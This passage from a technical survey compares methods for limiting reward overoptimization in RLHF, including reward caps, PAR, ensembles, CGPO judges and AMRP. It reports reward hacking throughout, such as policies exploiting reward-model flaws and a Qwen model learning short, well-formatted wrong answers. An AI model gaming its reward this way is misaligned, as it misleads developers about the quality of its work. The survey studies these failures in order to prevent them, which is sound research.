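The floor of 0.9 is relaxed three times as much as the floor of 0.5. The floor of 1.0, which no finite multiplier can meet, can then be treated like any other target. This would help when a target is unreachable, as the METEOR target probably was when Moskovitz and colleagues raised it by 10 percent.

A linear penalty h(u) = γu caps each multiplier at γ instead. A floor stays as it is if its multiplier is below γ, and otherwise is lowered until the multiplier equals γ. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) proves that capping the multipliers is equivalent to this kind of relaxation, which tends to affect only a few of the hardest constraints. Moskovitz and colleagues' bounds on their weights work similarly, but they can relax a target by an amount that nobody has chosen.

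The linear case also shows why limits on the multipliers can't be the only basis for setting targets. If every floor is so high that it has to be relaxed, every multiplier ends at its maximum value. The policy is then the same as one trained with those maximum values as fixed weights, so the developer is back to guessing weights.

Hounie and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers, not language models. In one experiment, several clients trained a shared model without pooling their data, and the constraints kept each client's loss close to the average. The constraints were harder to satisfy for clients with more examples of rare classes, and training relaxed those constraints more. When clients were ranked by accuracy under each method, 77 to 94 percent of ranks had higher accuracy with relaxed constraints than with fixed ones. The gains were at most 4.8 points, but the largest drops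 were between 9.1 and 23.3 points. In another experiment, the classifier had to recognize digits after rotation, scaling or shifting, whether or not the data required it. On shifted digits, accuracy was 95.2 percent with relaxed constraints, 93.7 with fixed ones and 94.6 with none.

The losses among the clients suggest a danger for language models. Meeting a safety requirement may reduce the objective a lot precisely because the reference policy often violates it, and a rule that relaxes such requirements would weaken this one most. Developers can give it a higher relaxation cost, but then they have to choose the costs well. *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Huan and Ribeiro, 2023) extends the approach to reinforcement learning, searching for the policy and the constraint levels together. It also needs a relaxation cost.

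Hounie and colleagues relax only inequalities, but a developer could extend their rule to exact targets, including one for a reward that training has to hold down with a negative multiplier. Relaxing that target would let the reward rise again, possibly past its proxy point, which the target was meant to prevent.

The KL divergence and multiplier needed to reach a target show how hard it is to reach, but they depend only on the reward's scores under the reference policy, not on true quality. Suppose one reward detects correct answers and another detects flattery, and the reference policy earns each 30 percent of the time. Raising either one alone to 0.9 requires a KL divergence of 0.79 nats from the reference policy and a multiplier of 3.04. If the reference policy instead flatters 60 percent of the time, the flattery target becomes easier to reach than the correctness target, and resilient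 learning would relax it less.

If the policy has to move far from the reference policy to reach a target, that is weak evidence that the target is too high, because reward models often become less reliable at that distance. A target that requires little movement can also be too high. In the legal reasoning run from *Better Call Reward*, accuracy fell while the policy barely moved, so this check would not have flagged a target set at the reward level the run had reached.

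## Capping, reshaping and checking rewards on each response

A target for an average reward does not limit the reward on any single response. Suppose a reward runs from 0 to 1 and has a target of 0.6. One policy scores 0.6 on every response. Another exploits a flaw in the reward model to score 1 on 60 percent of its responses and scores 0 on the rest. Both average 0.6, so the multiplier update is the same for both. Minimizing KL divergence favors whichever policy is closer to the reference policy, which may be the one that exploits the flaw.

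### Catastrophic Goodhart

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) describe an extreme version of this problem. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They treat the reward as true quality plus an error and examine how often the reference policy produces responses with extremely high scores. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t. Financial returns are a familiar example, while the normal distribution has a light tail.

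If the reference policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy reaches any average reward a developer could ask for with a KL divergence as close to zero as desired. The proof takes a high score t, raises the probability of scoring above it to c/t, and makes all other responses slightly less likely. The rare responses score more than t each, so together they add at least about c to the average. The divergence is roughly

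(c/t) · log(c/(t · p))

where p is the reference policy's probability of scoring above t. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks toward zero as t rises.

For example, suppose a response from the reference policy scores above t with probability 1/t³ for every t ≥ 1. The table shows what it takes to raise the average reward by 1 in this way.

| Score t | Responses above t before | Responses above t after | KL divergence (nats) |
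|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 7.5% | 0.25 |
| 100 | 1 in a million | 0.67% | 0.053 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 0.067% | 0.008 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.0067% | 0.001 |

If the rewards had the same standard deviation but followed a normal distribution, the same increase in reward would require a divergence of at least 0.67 nats. If quality has a light tail, a policy that barely diverges from the reference policy must have almost the same average quality, so nearly all of the gain in reward is error.

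Kwa and colleagues do not analyze reward targets, so the consequence for constrained RLHF is an inference. μ-PPO and ξ-PPO minimize the divergence subject to a target, and each row of the table meets the same target with less divergence than the row above. With heavy-tailed rewards, no policy would minimize the KL divergence, because the normalizing constant in the formula for that policy is infinite for every positive multiplier, and the divergence can approach zero without reaching it. A policy could therefore keep lowering the divergence by leaving almost every response unchanged and adding a very rare one with an enormous score. Developers would see the target met with a tiny divergence, but the responses would be no better. Lowering the target or requiring the reward to equal it exactly would not help, because the policy could adjust how often it gives the extreme response.

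Kwa and colleagues discuss a closely related case, in which a sigmoid limits the benefit of a higher average reward. Every near-optimal policy then has about the same quality as the reference policy, because once the average is high enough, reducing the divergence is worth more than raising the reward. Limiting the benefit of the average therefore doesn't prevent this problem, unlike limiting the reward of each response.

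The result does not apply to the dialogue experiment, where METEOR and intent cannot exceed 1. Training also reinforces only the responses it samples, so it would be unlikely to find one with a probability of one in a billion. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, and both appeared to have light tails. Scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were approximately normal, although one test on random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that would get high rewards from Starling 7B, one of the two reward models. Using the best sequence 1 percent of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

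Ordinary overoptimization can happen even when errors have light tails. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty raises quality without limit if quality has no upper bound, quality and error are independent, and both have light tails. Gao and colleagues nevertheless saw quality fall, probably because error and quality were not independent. An error that averages zero at every level of quality doesn't guarantee continued improvement either. For example, if only mediocre responses have large errors, in both directions, then the highest-scoring responses are almost all mediocre ones with large positive errors, and stricter selection stops improving quality.

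### Hard caps and thresholds

The simplest limit on a response's reward is a cap c, which replaces r with min(r, c). In the opening example, a cap of 0.6 leaves the first policy's average at 0.6 but lowers the second's to 0.36, because its exploitative responses now receive only 0.6 each. However, an exploitative response still receives as much reward as an honest one that scores 0.6.

In KL-penalized training, bounded rewards also limit how much more likely any response can become. If all rewards lie between 0 and B and the KL coefficient is β, the ideal policy makes no response more than exp(B/β) times as likely as it was under the reference policy. With B/β = 2, an exploit that appears in 1 in 1,000 of the reference policy's responses can rise to at most about 7 in 1,000. A Lagrange multiplier can remove this protection, because doubling the weight on a reward has the same effect as doubling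 B.

Caps can reduce overoptimization. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model, using PPO with different reward caps. Lower caps raised the policy's win rate against its starting model, as did increasing the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1.

A cap also removes differences in reward among good responses. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, where they used a reward model to guide Qwen3-8B's choice of tokens without any training. ARGS and controlled decoding both raise the probability of tokens that should lead to high-scoring responses. The table gives the average reward of the responses.

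| Reward used for guidance | ARGS | Controlled decoding |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2.95 | 2.95 |
| original reward | 3.26 | 3.10 |
| capped reward | 3.29 | 2.96 |
| soft threshold at the average score | 3.30 | 3.18 |
| soft threshold chosen by their method | 3.40 | 3.37 |

With controlled decoding, the cap removed nearly all the benefit of guidance. But these averages come from the original, uncapped reward model, so the comparison is valid only if higher scores above the cap mean better responses. If the reward model is unreliable in that range, the cap is supposed to remove those differences.

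The method in the last row treats reward design as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a choice and the other responds. The developer assigns each response a reward between 0 and B, knowing that training will bring the language model to the KL-penalized optimum for those rewards. The best assignment gives B to every response whose original score is above a threshold m and 0 to every response below it, where m is the average original score of the resulting policy. This is because making a response more likely raises the average only if that response scores above the average.

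Suppose five equally likely responses score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and exp(B/β) = 4. If the threshold lies between 3 and 4, the top two responses each get a weight of 4 and the others get a weight of 1. The weighted average is then (1 + 2 + 3 + 16 + 20)/11 = 3.82. This lies between 3 and 4, as assumed, so it is the threshold. In practice, the program estimates m for each prompt from ten sampled responses.

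A hard threshold erases even more differences than a cap, so Wang, Lin and colleagues use a smooth version, B · σ(α(r − m)), where m is the threshold and α sets how steep the change is. GPT-4 judged responses from models trained with this version to be at least as good as those from the original reward in 66.8 percent of comparisons on average, but this figure overstates the improvement because it includes ties. The method calculates m from the reward model's scores and assumes that those scores represent what the user wants, so m is not a proxy point. Only the bound B protects against errors in the scores, and developers still have to choose it.

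### Rewards that level off gradually

A transformed reward can level off without a sharp cutoff. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive one from a definition of success. They call a response good if people would prefer it to a reference response with reward r_ref. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of this is σ(r − r_ref). They want the trained policy to give the responses that the reference policy would give if it gave only good ones, which means multiplying each response's probability by its chance of being good. KL-penalized training multiplies probabilities by an exponential of the reward, so the reward that produces this result is the logarithm of that chance:

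u = log σ(r − r_ref)

The transformed reward u rises almost one for one with r well below the reference value and levels off toward zero above it. If two responses beat the reference with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999, training on the original rewards with a KL coefficient of 1 multiplies the likelihood of the second relative to the first by about ten. With the transformed reward, the factor is about 1.01. Few people could see the difference between two such responses, and the reward model probably can't measure it reliably.

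If the judgments on different qualities are independent for a given response, the sum of the transformed rewards is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good in every respect. A response that beats each of its two references with a probability of 0.9 has a 0.81 probability of being good on both counts. A response with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99 has a 0.45 probability. The original rewards add up to the same total for both responses, so ordinary training would not favor the balanced one. Independence would be doubtful for rewards such as METEOR and intent, which partly measure the same thing, and the sum would count that overlap twice.

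Fu and colleagues instead use the probability itself as the reward, in a method called Preference as Reward (PAR):

u = σ(r − r_ref)

Here r_ref is the score of a response from the reference policy. Their default averages u over ten such responses, but using one works about as well. Early in training, most responses score close to r_ref, where the sigmoid is steepest. The next table shows how much the training signal increases when a response improves by one point.

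| Change in r − r_ref | Original reward | Cap at 3 | log σ | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 to −3 | 1 | 1 | 0.970 | 0.029 |
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.380 | 0.231 |
| 3 to 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.030 | 0.029 |
| 6 to 7 | 1 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

The two transformations are almost the same for high-scoring responses but very different for poor ones. The log-sigmoid increases the reward most when a bad response improves, while PAR barely increases it. But the log-sigmoid has no lower limit, so a single terrible response can produce a very large negative reward.

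Both methods outperformed the original reward in the papers that proposed them. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model with separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. When they trained for one quality alone, the transformed reward gave higher win rates than the original at every level of KL divergence. When they combined the two rewards, the advantage was largest at high divergence, where the policy trained on the weighted sum of the original rewards had begun to overoptimize. The policy trained on transformed rewards also relied less on two shortcuts, formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional. One of the two evaluators was trained on the same preference data as the reward models and may share their errors, but the other, a general PaLM 2 model, gave similar results for the single rewards.

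Fu and colleagues compared methods after one pass through the training prompts, using DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. They measured win rates against the policy before reinforcement learning and corrected them for length.

| Method | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| original reward | 0.1 |
| clip to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0 |
| log-sigmoid | 47.6 |
| average the weights of five reward models | 60.7 |
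| rescale by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0 |
| PAR | 70.8 |

Clipping fails because its range is not fixed. The range rises with the running mean, which rises with the policy's scores.

The poor result for the log-sigmoid seems to conflict with the earlier study. One possible reason is that the log-sigmoid has no lower limit, and Fu and colleagues find that extreme rewards make the value function hard to train. Their KL coefficient was also only 0.005, whereas Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tried many values. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to raise the win rate of the best checkpoint, so its advantage over the original reward would be smaller if developers stopped each run at its best point. PAR's main benefit is that quality stays high for longer, which makes the exact stopping time less important.

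Later runs with four models support this description. PPO with the original reward collapsed on Gemma2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, while PAR remained stable. On Qwen3-4B, neither reward caused a collapse. PAR made less difference with GRPO, which has no value function to destabilize. Fu and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the variance of returns, but it is 1,000,000 at their discount factor of 0.999, so the experiments are much better evidence of stability than the theorem.

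### Which reference values remain to be chosen

Someone has to find the value for a hard cap, as for a target, and the log-sigmoid also needs a reference value for each reward. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues recommend the 85th percentile of the reference policy's scores on the same prompt, which they estimate by training small models on 64 responses per prompt. For harmlessness, they use the score of a stock refusal. The reference should be a good response that the policy can match and that the reward model can still judge reliably. Meeting the last condition is close to finding the proxy point.

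With several rewards, the reference values replace weights. A lower reference makes a reward level off sooner, so training concentrates on the others. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues set both references to the median in best-of-n sampling, where equal weights had worked best for the ordinary sum. In reinforcement learning, a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness had worked best, so they raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile. They therefore chose the references using a search over weights, which the method is supposed to make unnecessary.

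PAR takes its reference score from the reference policy's responses, and calibration to demonstrations takes it from an example answer, so neither needs a percentile. PAR still fixes the range of scores over which the reward levels off. Multiplying all scores by 3 would make the sigmoid three times as steep, and Fu and colleagues do not settle how steep it should be.

### Pooling several reward models

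Another option is to train several reward models for the same quality and give a response less credit when they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* compares three ways of combining k scores:

- **Mean:** (1/k) Σ rᵢ
- **Worst case:** min rᵢ
- **Uncertainty-weighted:** mean − λ · variance

Suppose five models give one response scores of 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 and 6.0, and all give another response 2.5. The first response has the higher mean, 2.8 to 2.5, because of one outlier. The second has the higher worst-case score, 2.5 to 1.9, and the higher uncertainty-weighted score with λ = 0.5, 2.5 to 1.5.

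*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested these rules with five reward models of 44 million parameters and used a larger gold model as the trusted evaluator. In some tests, the researchers reversed a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. In best-of-n sampling, the two conservative rules showed no overoptimization with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, while using the mean led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy. In PPO, the conservative rules reduced overoptimization but needed a KL coefficient of 0.01 to prevent it. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably.

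Pooling works only if the models' errors differ. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used preferences from human annotators and found pooling less reliable. They pretrained five models with different random seeds and fine-tuned each five times. All 25 reward models for a task had similar accuracy on ordinary test data, but their scores differed on responses from optimized policies. The scores differed more between models with different pretraining, so those models made better ensembles. In best-of-n summarization, the win rate was 85.3 percent with a single model, 87.3 percent with five models that shared their pretraining, and 90 percent with five that did not.

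Even separately pretrained models shared some errors. About 8 percent of the assistant responses in the preference data were lists, but after training against the ensemble, roughly 50 percent of responses were. In one summarization task, summaries became twice as long and copied more from the source. In another, which rewarded factual consistency, they became shorter and left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble gave these features high scores, so neither the minimum score nor the variance could reveal the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to show uncertainty near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses, but far from the training data their members can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

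Prompt-specific offsets also make pooling difficult, because taking the minimum may just select the model with the lowest offset. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a term to the training loss that keeps the sum of the two rewards in each preference pair close to zero.

### Judges that check each response

Xu and colleagues at Meta (2024), in *The Perfect Blend*, replace limits on scores with direct checks of each response. In their method, constrained generative policy optimization (CGPO), judges check whether a response satisfies the constraints for its task. Some judges are programs that can run code or compare a math answer with the correct one. Others are language models that look for factual errors, unsafe content or unnecessary refusals. In one version of the algorithm, a response that passes every check gets a reward of σ(r − r_ref), as in PAR, and any other response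 gets zero.

Under CGPO, a policy can't make up for violations on some responses with high scores on others, as it could with an average target. In the opening example, the exploitative responses would earn nothing if a judge recognized the exploit. Gating by a primary reward follows the same principle, but correctness is the only check.

Xu and colleagues report that CGPO improved on PPO by 7.4 percent on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general chat, and by 12.5 percent on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts. PPO overoptimized severely on coding benchmarks, while CGPO did not. But CGPO gives each type of task its own reward model, judges and training settings, so the overall comparison with PPO doesn't show how much the judges contributed. The judges catch only the failures that developers have anticipated, and a policy can learn to produce bad responses that a language-model judge wrongly accepts.

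### Keeping several rewards apart

All the methods so far transform or check rewards before training combines them, but combining them can also cause problems. Suppose there are two rewards and GRPO samples two responses to a prompt. If the first response earns neither reward and the second earns one, the totals are 0 and 1, which normalize to −1 and 1. If the second response earns both, the totals are 0 and 2, which also normalize to −1 and 1, so earning both rewards counts no more than earning one.

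Like constrained versions of GRPO, MO-GRPO (Ichihara et al., 2025) normalizes each reward within the group before adding the rewards together. In the example, the better response gets 1 for earning one reward and 2 for earning both. Each reward also has the same influence regardless of its units. GDPO (2026) also normalizes rewards separately, then normalizes the combined result again. But the rewards may not be equally important, and neither method limits how high any of them can rise.

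In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026), Yuan, Fan and colleagues studied a three-reward case of the problem described in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, where valid but easy rewards crowd out a harder one. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on math problems with equally weighted rewards for accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973, but the accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The policy had learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers, which earn the format and length rewards.

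Their remedy, adaptive multi-reward projection (AMRP), changes the weights during training. Let μ be a reward's recent average, s its standard deviation, Δ its latest change, and μ̄ the mean of all the rewards' averages. With the default settings, each reward gets a priority of

softplus(5(μ̄ − μ)) · (1 + s/μ) · softplus(−5Δ), where softplus(z) = log(1 + e^z)

The first factor is large for a reward that lags behind the others, the second for one that varies a lot, and the third for one that is falling. The program then rescales the priorities so that the weights average 1. Suppose each reward is either 0 or 1, accuracy averages 0.2, format and length each average 0.95, and none of these averages is changing. The weights become about 2.78 for accuracy and 0.11 for each of the others. A short, well-formatted wrong answer earns 0.22, compared with 2 under equal weights.

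The table gives average results on three math benchmarks, in percent.

| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| none | 55.9 | 25.6 |
| GRPO, equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 |
| GRPO, fixed weights of 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 for the others | 45.9 | 97.2 |
| GDPO, equal weights | 52.5 | 86.2 |
| PPO, equal weights | 54.3 | 53.5 |
| GRPO with AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 |
| GDPO with AMRP | 57.2 | 66.4 |
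| PPO with AMRP | 57.8 | 49.3 |

GDPO's separate normalization recovered most of the accuracy that ordinary GRPO lost, but GDPO still did worse than the untrained model. AMRP raised accuracy with all three algorithms but made formatting less consistent. Yuan and colleagues say that AMRP and GDPO complement each other, yet GRPO with AMRP was more accurate than GDPO with AMRP.

Evidence from open-ended chat is weaker. AMRP raised the overall score only from 78.9 to 79.5 on the same Qwen model, and that score came from the reward model used in training. AMRP also has no targets. It assumes that all rewards share a comparable scale and that a lagging one should get more weight. If the lagging reward is flawed, AMRP pushes the policy harder toward exploiting it, whereas a constraint would stop pushing once the reward reached its target.

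The following table compares these methods with a target on the average reward.

| Method | What it limits | What developers choose in advance | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target on the average | average reward over all responses | a target for each reward | exploitative and poor responses can average out to the target |
| Hard cap | reward for one response | the cap | good responses above the cap all count the same, as do exploits |
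| Stackelberg reward shaping | reward for one response | reward bound, KL coefficient and steepness | the reward model may be wrong about which responses exceed the threshold |
| Log-sigmoid | benefit of scoring above a reference | a reference value for each reward | the reward levels off too early or too late, and very low scores have no limit |
| PAR | reward for one response, in both directions | steepness and number of reference responses | very poor responses give little signal |
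| Conservative pooling | credit when reward models disagree | the reward models and pooling rule | all the models make the same mistake |
| CGPO | credit for responses that fail a check | judges and constraints for each task | judges miss a violation or nobody has written a check for it |
| MO-GRPO and GDPO | influence of a reward's scale and spread | relative importance of the rewards | easy rewards can still crowd out hard ones |
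| AMRP | influence of rewards that are already high | a common scale and sensitivity settings | weight moves to a lagging reward even if it is flawed |
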